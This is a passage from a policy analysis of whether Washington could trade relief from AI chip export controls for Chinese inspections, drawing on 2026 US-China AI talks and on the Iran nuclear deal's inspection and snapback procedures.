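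McGuire opposes an agreement for now, and he comes close to opposing relief from export controls permanently. He would keep the controls out of the talks altogether. He notes that the Americans and Soviets never helped each other build nuclear weapons, and thinks the US and China shouldn't help each other build advanced AI either. In the podcast debate he said that enduring US policy should be to have as large a lead as possible. He also said that a safety deal wouldn't require handing over technology, because China would want the deal for its own protection.

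So in McGuire's version of "pressure first", Washington would keep the controls and offer limits on its own AI, instead of trading relief later. Anthropic's memo doesn't specify what Washington should do with its leverage, so it is compatible with a later sale of chips, but Amodei's position in September is hard to reconcile with one.

The weak point in McGuire's plan is China's motive to cooperate. If Washington will never lift the controls, China can't win relief by cooperating, so its only motive would be fear of American AI. China would also have to believe that a country two years ahead would restrain itself. If Congress or the AI companies refused to accept that restraint, relief would be the obvious thing left to offer, and the two governments could end up discussing a trade of relief for inspections after all.

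### Whether pressure brings inspectors closer

Paul Triolo was responding to Anthropic's memo when he gave the warning about sharper denial quoted in Domino Theory, but it also applies to McGuire. He says Anthropic never explains in the memo why safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage, and he objects to how it publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and theft. Official Chinese reactions partly support him. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the memo inexplicably ill-timed, and after Amodei's essay the foreign ministry warned that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

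Beijing confirmed plans for an AI dialogue in the week after Anthropic's memo. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that month that he doubted the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. In November his department pushed through the rule on remote access to chips just before he left for more talks on AI safety. The talks had produced little up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). McGuire could blame the lack of progress on too little pressure, and Triolo could blame it on too much. Maximum pressure has not really been tested. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes even the November rule as an attempt to tighten the controls without overly antagonising Beijing.

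Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if on-chip verification becomes useful, presumably because an American-designed feature can't monitor a Huawei processor. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile.

None of these writers argues for tightening the controls now to get more in exchange for relief later, but that is the version of "not yet" that would lead to a trade. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, tighter controls leave Chinese firms so short of computing power that the same package of relief is worth 16 to China instead of 10, and the United States loses 16 by granting it. China loses 6 by admitting inspectors, so it would still gain 10 overall, but the United States would give up 16 to gain 15 and would refuse. Pressure that works makes China more willing to trade and the United States less willing, so postponing the trade can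 easily mean that it never happens.

Washington could get around this by offering less. Half the package would be worth 8 to China, which would leave China 2 ahead and the United States 7 ahead, compared with the 5 the United States would get today. Waiting would therefore let Washington get the same access for fewer chips. But if Chinese suppliers improved so much that the whole package was worth only 5 to Beijing, it would no longer make up for what China would lose by admitting inspectors.

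Anthropic sees little sign of that, pointing out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling. The programmes' age shows that Beijing would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made it spend more. Tarun Chhabra, one of the architects of the controls, quoted Xi's April 2025 call to "face up to the gap" in AI in his Senate testimony, and warned that China was mobilising vast resources to catch up (Chhabra 2025). His warning also suggests that when China's leaders see a gap, their first response is to spend money on closing it. McGuire would probably say the gap was still small enough for them to hope to close it.

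Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from six to 12. By 2030 the ratio could be between five and 17, depending mainly on how well China expands its own chip production. If the strategy is to wait for Beijing to give in, the controls on chipmaking tools therefore matter more than the controls on chips, because they affect how much Chinese fabs can make by then.

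## The case that relief no longer buys much

Mallaby and McGuire disagree about whether Washington should ever ease the controls, but both assume that China badly wants it to. Other writers doubt this, or think chips don't belong in safety talks whatever China wants. If Beijing no longer values relief enough to let inspectors into its fabs, no trade is possible. Washington could then keep the controls out of AI talks and decide on each separately.

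### Reasons to keep chips out of the talks

The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers move them through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Countries also increasingly benefit from using AI throughout their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that. Chatham House therefore faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating advanced chips as something to withhold or bargain with. It proposes adding other controls, including limits on computing power for training, restrictions on who can query a model and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

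This argument is mostly about what the controls do for the United States, with little on what China would give up to have them lifted. Mallaby draws the opposite conclusion from much the same premise. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its main example of a way around those limits is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025, points out that DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, so the example is better evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with good chips than of how they would manage without them.

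MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, leave chips out for a different reason. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings at which technical experts from both governments compare how they test AI models and reduce the risks of hacking, weapons development and failures in critical infrastructure. These meetings would not be negotiations. Each government would adopt the precautions it thought sensible, without waiting for the other to do the same. The model is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, in which neither president made his own restraint depend on the other's.

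They specifically reject a deal close to Mallaby's proposal, in which China would get more powerful chips in return for constraining its open-source models. Discussions of export controls could go ahead separately. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the experts had built up some trust.

Talks of this kind don't need inspectors because nobody makes promises to check. The advice may well be good for a first exchange on AI risks, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a limit on training runs, which the two governments would have to negotiate and verify.

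In a later article, *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) says that China's authorities do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit the dependence at any time. He says they know Huawei's chips will lag behind Nvidia's for training, but prefer a temporary gap to permanent dependence. He thinks the controls only speed up China's push for self-sufficiency, and he favours relaxing them. Mallaby would ask for something in return, but on MacCarthy's account the United States could ask for little.

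### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

China did ask for relief in 2024. When the two governments met in Geneva that May, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. According to Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist in Chinese technology quoted in The Korea Times, Xi also regularly raised the controls with Biden.

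In 2025 chip controls became part of trade negotiations. Beijing asked for looser controls that summer, and in October Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to pause their escalating tariffs and export controls. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit mentions neither AI nor chip controls. It says China will address American concerns about shortages of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It also says a new Board of Trade will cover only "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips.

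Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI safety in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who attended, said nobody brought up export controls. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House announced much the same but called the subject "super intelligence". Xi came closest to mentioning the controls when he said, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other.

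The third summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures. But in its account of the meeting, Beijing did not mention chips and called for better coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The newspaper adds that it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover or how it would work.

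Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account is more general and mentions no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator, and nothing in the Chinese account goes that far.

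As of early December, the next meeting was to take place at the G20 summit in Miami on the 14th and 15th. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, lists AI regulation among the expected topics. Trump said on 4 December that he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026).

The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans in charge of some decisions. None of this gives either side a right to inspect anything, and the Chinese demand for relief no longer appears in the official record.

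That disappearance has several possible explanations. Chan thinks China has become more confident in its own chip industry, which would support MacCarthy. Paul Triolo suggests that powerful groups in both countries oppose concessions, so neither government would admit to progress on the controls even if there were some. Beijing also had little to gain by asking, because in September the Americans had refused to discuss national security controls. The leaders' statements seem to leave out anything that would cause tension. The silence in Shenzhen came two days after Beijing had threatened to retaliate over chips, so it is particularly weak evidence of indifference.

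### Who in China wants Nvidia's chips

Trade in the H200 is better evidence than the summits. By the time of the May summit, Washington had approved sales to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was holding them up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the argument within China in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University. China's leading AI companies want the computing power, especially for work that domestic chips can't yet do. Security officials are suspicious and will accept American chips only for a short time, until a Chinese system can replace them.

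Beijing has since let a small number of companies buy limited quantities. The Korea Times reports that the delay left Nvidia with unsold H200s and a $400 million charge in the first half of the year. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, even though he thought its chip industry was probably many years behind.

Bessent's remark is limited evidence of demand, because if the Chinese government caps purchases, the number of orders mostly reflects the cap. TrendForce's sales forecast also doesn't measure what Chinese companies would buy if neither government restricted their choice. American exporters apply for licences to sell to particular customers, so Washington's approvals suggest that some Chinese companies were ready to buy.

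For an inspection deal, though, the government's view matters more than the companies'. Alibaba or DeepSeek might be willing to pay a high price for Nvidia chips, but neither can let American inspectors into SMIC. The companies' shortage of computing power would help the deal only if it persuaded China's leaders to change their minds. The leaders have been reluctant about Nvidia chips for some time. Rhodium Group notes that energy efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred companies from installing the H20 chip, though Beijing didn't necessarily enforce them.

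Even if China's leaders came to want Nvidia's chips, they might expect to get them without admitting inspectors. When the Trump administration reopened sales of the H20 in 2025, it argued that American companies should be able to compete with whatever Huawei could make. Rhodium Group calls this approach a "sliding scale". If Washington allows sales of better chips each time Huawei's chips improve, China can obtain relief by supporting Huawei, which it wants to do anyway.

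China can also trade minerals for relief from chip controls. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Washington had lifted the H20 ban in return for access to rare earth magnets. Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Whichever was right, Beijing has good reason to think that its control of rare earths gives it influence over American chip policy. Exporting magnets is much less intrusive than admitting foreign inspectors to a fab, and Beijing can stop the exports if Washington breaks the deal.

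All this evidence concerns the H20 and H200. Nobody has offered China the B200 on similar terms, and its leaders might find it harder to turn down a chip with a much larger performance advantage. But if they mainly fear dependence on the United States, a better chip would make the problem worse, because Chinese companies would rely on it more.

### Memory and machines

In 2025, Beijing instead complained that the controls prevented Chinese companies from making their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). It reportedly wanted the controls on HBM loosened. An insider told the Financial Times that relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC.

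Beijing made the request less than a month after Washington had promised to reopen H20 sales, so it was asking for more than the finished chips on offer. The request also fits China's policy of self-reliance. Chinese companies that buy Nvidia processors have less reason to buy from Huawei, whereas HBM lets Huawei finish processors of its own. China would still depend on foreign suppliers for the memory, but it could treat that dependence as temporary and stockpile while the supply lasted. Rhodium Group says Chinese companies had already used gaps in the American rules to stockpile it.

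This evidence is more than a year old. Chinese memory makers may have reduced China's need for foreign HBM since then, and the public accounts of the 2026 summits don't mention HBM. But this is still the clearest case of the Chinese government, rather than Chinese companies, asking for a particular kind of relief.

With chipmaking tools, Beijing seems most anxious to keep what it has. The Senate's version of the annual defence act, which Congress usually passes, includes the MATCH Act, which would end foreign servicing of China's DUV machines. Triolo expects China to respond to any new controls with further restrictions on rare earths and the equipment for processing them, because Chinese officials would regard the controls as a breach of the Busan truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) also found that Beijing was trying to prevent new tariffs and export controls.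 After Shenzhen, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quoted Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying it was "very important for China" to stop the spiral of additional controls.

These protests show that export controls still matter to Beijing, which counts against the broadest version of the third view. They don't show that Beijing would accept inspections to have the existing controls removed. People often object more strongly to losing something than to never having had it, and governments probably do too. China currently gets the servicing it needs without admitting inspectors, and it would first respond to a threat to cut off that servicing with a threat of its own. That could change if the MATCH Act became law and the Dutch and Japanese governments went along with it. As yields in Chinese fabs fell, Beijing would be asking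 to regain servicing it urgently needed.

Chinese fabs have bought many DUV machines since 2023, so demand for more of the top-end DUV scanners is probably strong too. An EUV machine would presumably be worth more than anything else on the list. But the published accounts of the summits don't mention either machine, so it is hard to say what the Chinese government would give for them.

Rhodium Group separates the controls that the United States bargains with from "foundational" ones, which are meant to hold back Chinese chip production, and it puts controls on chipmaking tools in the second group. Washington has been most willing to release finished chips, but Beijing itself limits those. Beijing is more interested in goods that would help China make its own chips, which Washington has stronger reasons to withhold.

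### What Beijing might still pay for

HBM looks like the best thing to offer in exchange for inspections. The Chinese government has reportedly asked for it, it supports Huawei instead of competing with it, and Washington could release it in small amounts. Servicing of DUV machines would be the next best offer, but only after China had lost it or was about to. China almost certainly wouldn't grant access to a fab in exchange for the H200.

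Washington could test this by offering to license a fixed quantity of HBM for delivery to one named packaging plant, on condition that US officials carry out an end-use check there. If Beijing accepted, relief could still secure some access, though a visit to one plant is much less than continuous monitoring at SMIC. If Beijing asked for the memory without the visit, it would want relief, but not enough to allow the inspection. If it turned down HBM offered without conditions, or capped imports as it has with the H200, MacCarthy's account would apply to memory as well as processors.

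A refusal of the conditional offer would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might doubt that Washington would keep delivering. China's handling of the H200 could help, and Lee suggests watching how many chips arrive and what companies use them for, to see whether the security officials or the supporters of faster development are winning. If Beijing raised its cap substantially while the United States was still tightening other controls, it would be relying on an unreliable supplier because it needed the computing power. Relief would then be worth more to China's leaders than their public statements suggest.

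## What the Iran nuclear deal shows about relief for inspections

Nobody has traded relief from chip controls for inspections. The nearest precedent is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Iran limited its nuclear programme and gave the IAEA's inspectors unusually broad access to it. In return, the other parties lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the programme. The exchange worked for a little over two years. The United States then withdrew, although inspectors were still finding that Iran was keeping to its limits. By late 2026, inspectors could not visit the sites that worried them most.

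China was a party to the agreement, so its negotiators would probably have this history in mind if the United States offered them a similar deal.

### What Iran accepted

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to a few per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), to which the agreement is attached, sets out how far Iran could enrich uranium and how long each limit would last. Most of these periods began on "Implementation Day", which fell on 16 January 2016.

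| Commitment | Length | Would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium (as uranium hexafluoride) | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment at the underground plant at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
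| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

Inspectors could visit the main enrichment site at Natanz every day. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, give them long-term visas and office space, and let them use electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously.

A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the IAEA was to track both from an early stage. Inspectors followed uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant. Iran declared its stock of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, and inspectors could number and count them. Iran also had to declare the machines that made these parts and let the IAEA monitor them continuously, to confirm that the machines were used to make centrifuges only for permitted purposes.

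The Iran deal's monitoring of the machines that make centrifuge rotors is a close precedent for monitoring chipmaking tools. As with counting AI chips at packaging plants and checking the count against fab logs, a cheater would have to falsify several records so that they agree with one another. But the scale was much smaller. The agreement left Iran with about 6,100 centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow, fewer than the number of AI chips in a single 10,000-chip data centre. Rotor-making machines are also far simpler than lithography scanners, and their logs are presumably worth much less to a competitor.

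The IAEA could ask to see places Iran had not declared. It first had to explain its concern and request clarification. If the answer didn't settle the matter, it could request access in writing, and then Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on a visit or an alternative. If they failed, the Joint Commission, a committee of the eight parties, had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more days to carry it out:

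14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

Under the Iran nuclear deal, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could decide a dispute over inspectors' access. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left, the remaining Western members needed a vote from Russia or China. A chip agreement between only the United States and China would have no majority to settle disputes, and China would be unlikely to join a larger committee in which it expected to be outvoted.

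Critics complained that 24 days gave Iran time to hide evidence. Uranium is hard to hide completely because inspectors can find microscopic particles long after someone has moved it. But a data centre operator could truck away thousands of chips in 24 days and leave only empty racks, so chip inspectors would need a much shorter deadline.

### Iran went first

The agreement took effect on "Adoption Day", 18 October 2015. Over the next three months Iran had to put its surplus centrifuges into storage, get rid of most of its enriched uranium and complete the arrangements for monitoring. It had to remove the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and fill the openings with concrete. The Western governments prepared their relief in advance but timed it to begin when the IAEA reported that Iran had finished.

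American sanctions relief was less secure than European relief. The EU repealed most of the relevant provisions, while the US president waived sanctions but left them in American law. Both sides postponed the steps that would be hardest to undo until October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day. The president was then supposed to ask Congress for permanent changes to the law, and Iran was supposed to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

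Most of the relief came all at once, but the agreement provided for one small part to come in instalments. If Iran couldn't buy fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, the other parties would supply uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, about 5 kg at a time. They would deliver each batch only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had turned the previous one into fuel or into targets for making medical isotopes. Here the relief was itself sensitive, as chips would be in a deal with China.

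### How governments could sell Iran sensitive goods

Iran still couldn't freely buy nuclear equipment, or "dual-use" goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Governments that wanted to permit such sales had to use a procurement channel. The steps, as the Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains them, were:

1. The exporting government sent the Security Council a description of the goods, the buyer, the intended use and the exact place of use. An Iranian authority had to certify the use.
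2. A working group of the JCPOA states, including Iran, had 20 working days to make a recommendation, or 30 if a member asked for more time. It could recommend approval only by consensus.
3. If the group did not approve, two of its members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, which had ten working days and also needed a consensus.
4. The Security Council had five working days to reject the recommendation. Otherwise it stood.

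Any one member, including the United States while it belonged to the group, could therefore block a sale. The exporting government also had to obtain the right to check how and where Iran used the goods, and be able to exercise that right. Iran had to let in the IAEA for items on the nuclear list and let the exporting state carry out the check for dual-use goods, with experts from the Joint Commission if necessary.

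A lithography scanner licensed for a particular Chinese fab would be a similar sale, because the machine would have ordinary commercial uses but could also serve the activity that the agreement limits, and the seller would be allowed to inspect it. BIS has had trouble carrying out end-use checks in China. Under the Iranian arrangement, governments had to agree on the right to check before the goods shipped, while the seller could still refuse to send them.

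The channel worked, but on a very small scale. By June 2021, five countries had submitted 52 proposals (Byrne Nason, *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator*, 2021). The Security Council had approved 37 of them, about seven a year, and rejected five, and exporters' governments had withdrawn the other ten. Decisions took 50 days on average. The working group had met 99 times by May 2025 and had no proposals left to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

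There is some evidence that Iran did not bypass the channel while the agreement was working. A UN official told the UN Security Council (2017) that the Secretary-General knew of no nuclear-related sales to Iran in breach of the resolution. But he had only a year of experience to draw on, and secret purchases may take longer to discover. The channel also handled too little trade to test how well its checks would work with a large volume of sales.

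A similar channel for chips would probably suit scanners best. They are few, expensive and hard to move, and a buyer who already waits months for one could wait another 50 days for approval. The channel would suit spare parts less well, because a fab with a broken machine couldn't wait that long for each one. AI chips fall in between. A few large customers could order them in bulk, but inspectors would then have to check that the chips stayed where they were first delivered.

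### Why a veto could not stop snapback

Western governments also wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally a sanctions resolution needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked a new one. The "snapback" procedure prevented this by changing what the Council voted on.

Any state in the JCPOA could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The United States, the United Kingdom or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, even if Russia and China voted for it. Germany could also start the process, though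 it had no veto.

A complaining party was supposed to try the agreement's dispute procedure first, which took up to 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. The 30-day countdown at the Council came next, so the whole process could take 65 days. The complaining state could stop the countdown by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the problem.

The drafting left unclear whether a country that had left the agreement could still trigger snapback. The Trump administration tried to do so in 2020, two years after leaving. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution named the United States as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change this. The Biden administration withdrew the American letters in February 2021. A more precise definition of who could use the procedure, and for how long, might have avoided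 the dispute.

Snapback protected Western governments against Iranian cheating, but Iran had much less protection if those governments broke the deal. The United States promised to make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the agreement, and that its administration would not reimpose the sanctions. If it broke that promise, Iran could complain to the Joint Commission or stop carrying out its own commitments, but it had no way to restore the relief.

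### What the exchange delivered

Iran kept to the main limits while the relief lasted. The IAEA was still certifying its compliance in February 2019, nine months after the American withdrawal, according to the Wikipedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*. Iran didn't always cooperate enthusiastically, and the Washington Institute notes that the agency asked it to be more "timely and proactive", which a senior American official took as a pointed complaint. But that request concerned slow cooperation rather than a breach of the limits, and the American withdrawal was not a response to inspectors catching Iran exceeding them.

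Iran's gains came mostly from oil. Its crude exports roughly doubled after January 2016, to more than two million barrels a day. Trade that depended on long-term finance or American licences recovered less. The agreement allowed Iran to buy passenger aircraft, and Iran Air ordered about a hundred from Airbus. Airbus had delivered only three when the United States revoked the licences in 2018.

Many banks avoided Iran even before then. The American waivers covered sanctions on foreigners, so American banks still couldn't handle most Iranian business, and foreign banks feared losing access to dollars.

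Snapback reassured Washington, but it made relief less valuable to Iran because it must have made banks and companies more cautious. A bank considering a ten-year loan knew that UN sanctions could return within about two months. The resolution protected existing contracts from retroactive penalties only if they also complied with the old sanctions, so a company couldn't count on finishing the business that relief had made possible.

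In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement, reimposed American sanctions and began what his administration called a "maximum pressure" campaign. The remaining parties wanted to keep the deal, but their companies needed the American market more than the Iranian one. Iran's oil exports fell to a fraction of their earlier level. In December 2020 Iran wrote to the UN that American sanctions had made its benefits from the deal "almost completely inaccessible".

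Iran responded a year later, on 8 May 2019, by announcing that it would suspend some of its commitments and threatening to go further in 60 days unless the other parties protected it from the sanctions. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's other voluntary transparency measures. The IAEA negotiated a temporary arrangement under which its equipment kept recording and storing data, so that the agency could later reconstruct what it had missed. Iran and the IAEA extended this arrangement only until 24 June. Meanwhile, Iran installed more advanced centrifuges and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the 3.67 per cent limit.

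France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not trigger snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, until it was close to expiring. It would have ended with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day. The three countries triggered it on 28 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. If they had waited another month, the resolution would have expired before the procedure was complete.

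On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a permanent member's veto. A week later Russia and China tried to postpone the sanctions until April 2026, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), but the Council rejected that too.

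The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, including an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear-related technology. Snapback also abolished the procurement channel. The voting procedure worked as its drafters intended, but it did not restore the inspections. China and Russia dispute that the Europeans were entitled to use the procedure.

### Where inspections stand

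Iran's inspection record since 2018 shows that inspectors had two separate layers of access. In 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring under the JCPOA, but as a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it still had to accept basic safeguards at its declared sites. Inspectors therefore still knew roughly how much enriched uranium it had. They estimated its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). With further enrichment, that could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

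Inspectors were due that same day to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before. But Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors never saw the plant, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the war, but in September 2025 the two signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the agreement covered every facility, while Iran's foreign minister said it "does not create access" for inspectors (Daily Sabah, *New cooperation framework with Iran to cover 'all facilities'*, 2025). In October Grossi said inspectors were back in Iran but still couldn't enter the three plants the Americans had bombed (Massoud, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*,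 2025).

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June Grossi said that inspectors could work only at sites Iran chose, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years.

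The IAEA then asked for gradual steps that could lead back to normal inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister refused access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

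At the start of December 2026, inspectors still didn't know what had happened to the 440.9 kg of uranium. Grossi had said in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. Satellites may be able to detect construction work, but they can't locate a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

### What the history supports

Supporters of trading relief for inspections can fairly argue that sanctions relief helped secure access that Iran had no other reason to grant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require Iran to let international inspectors continuously monitor the machines that made its centrifuge parts. Iran agreed to 20 years of this monitoring in exchange for relief, and it kept to the deal for longer than the United States did.

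The extra monitoring also outlasted the relief by 33 months, from May 2018 to February 2021. Iran exceeded the limits on enrichment well before it ended the extra monitoring. Perhaps it hoped that the next American president would return to the agreement and wanted to make that easier. A government that has lost its relief won't necessarily expel the inspectors at once.

Iran cooperated partly to get relief, but also because broad sanctions had hurt its economy for years and its leaders had reason to fear an attack. McGuire could therefore cite Iran as another country that accepted intrusive inspection under pressure. But Iran accepted it only when the other side also offered to lift the sanctions, and McGuire would rule out a similar offer on chip controls.

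Events after 2018 fit McGuire's argument less well. The United States applied "maximum pressure", the phrase he now uses for China, for the rest of Trump's first term, and Iran responded by enriching more uranium and allowing less inspection. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was reacting to a broken agreement, and nobody has yet broken an inspection agreement with China. Still, advocates of pressure can't assume that a government will respond by admitting inspectors.

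Critics of the JCPOA, including Trump, objected that it gave Iran sanctions relief it could use for anything in exchange for temporary limits. The agreement's dates support their point about temporary limits. If everyone had honoured it, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026. Iran had also planned to build more advanced machines by then, and the UN Security Council would already have ended its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

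But if the deal had survived, Iran would still have been limited to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent until 2031, and inspectors would have monitored its centrifuge production until 2036. Instead, Iran built up more than 400 kg enriched to 60 per cent, and nobody outside the country knows where it is. The expiring limits look better compared with what followed than with a permanent ban, which Iran had not accepted. Critics can reply that the deal preserved the plants and expertise that made the later enrichment possible, so it only postponed some of the danger.

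With AI, a ten-year limit on chips would become meaningless long before it expired unless the parties kept revising it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as estimated earlier, that capability would need only about 1/59,000 as much computation after ten years.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

The resolution states that the JCPOA should not set a precedent for any other state. Negotiators could still learn from it, but the two cases differ enough to change some of the lessons.

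Sanctions relief mostly gave Iran money and customers. The American and European lists of relief cover oil, banking, insurance, shipping, gold, aircraft and cars. They do not include centrifuges, and the procurement channel kept sensitive goods under separate control. Iran could sell a million more barrels of oil without adding to the uranium that inspectors had to count. By contrast, a million more AI chips in China would add a million chips to the inspectors' count and supply the capability that the inspections were meant to track.

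Money can pay for weapons too, so the JCPOA's critics were right that sanctions relief harmed Western security. But the harm was indirect and depended on how Iran spent the money, which left more room for a bargain than there is with chip controls. In the earlier illustration, relief worth 10 to China also harmed the United States by 10. If sanctions relief worth 10 to Iran harmed the West by only 3, and inspection was again worth 15, the West's net gain would be 12 instead of 5.

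A chip deal would also differ in which side takes the step that is harder to reverse. Iran had to dispose of uranium and fill part of a reactor with concrete before it received sanctions relief, which Washington could easily cancel. In a chip deal, Washington would send goods it might never get back, while China could quickly end the inspectors' access. The JCPOA's main weakness was that Iran couldn't rely on its relief. China could rely on the chips it had already received, though not on later deliveries or servicing, and the United States would have more reason to worry about losing the inspections after it had delivered the chips.

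For the same reason, reluctant banks are less of a problem for chip relief than they were for the Iran deal. Nvidia and ASML want to sell to China, and a delivered chip is useful even if nobody will finance the next one. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases have been a bigger obstacle than any reluctance among sellers.

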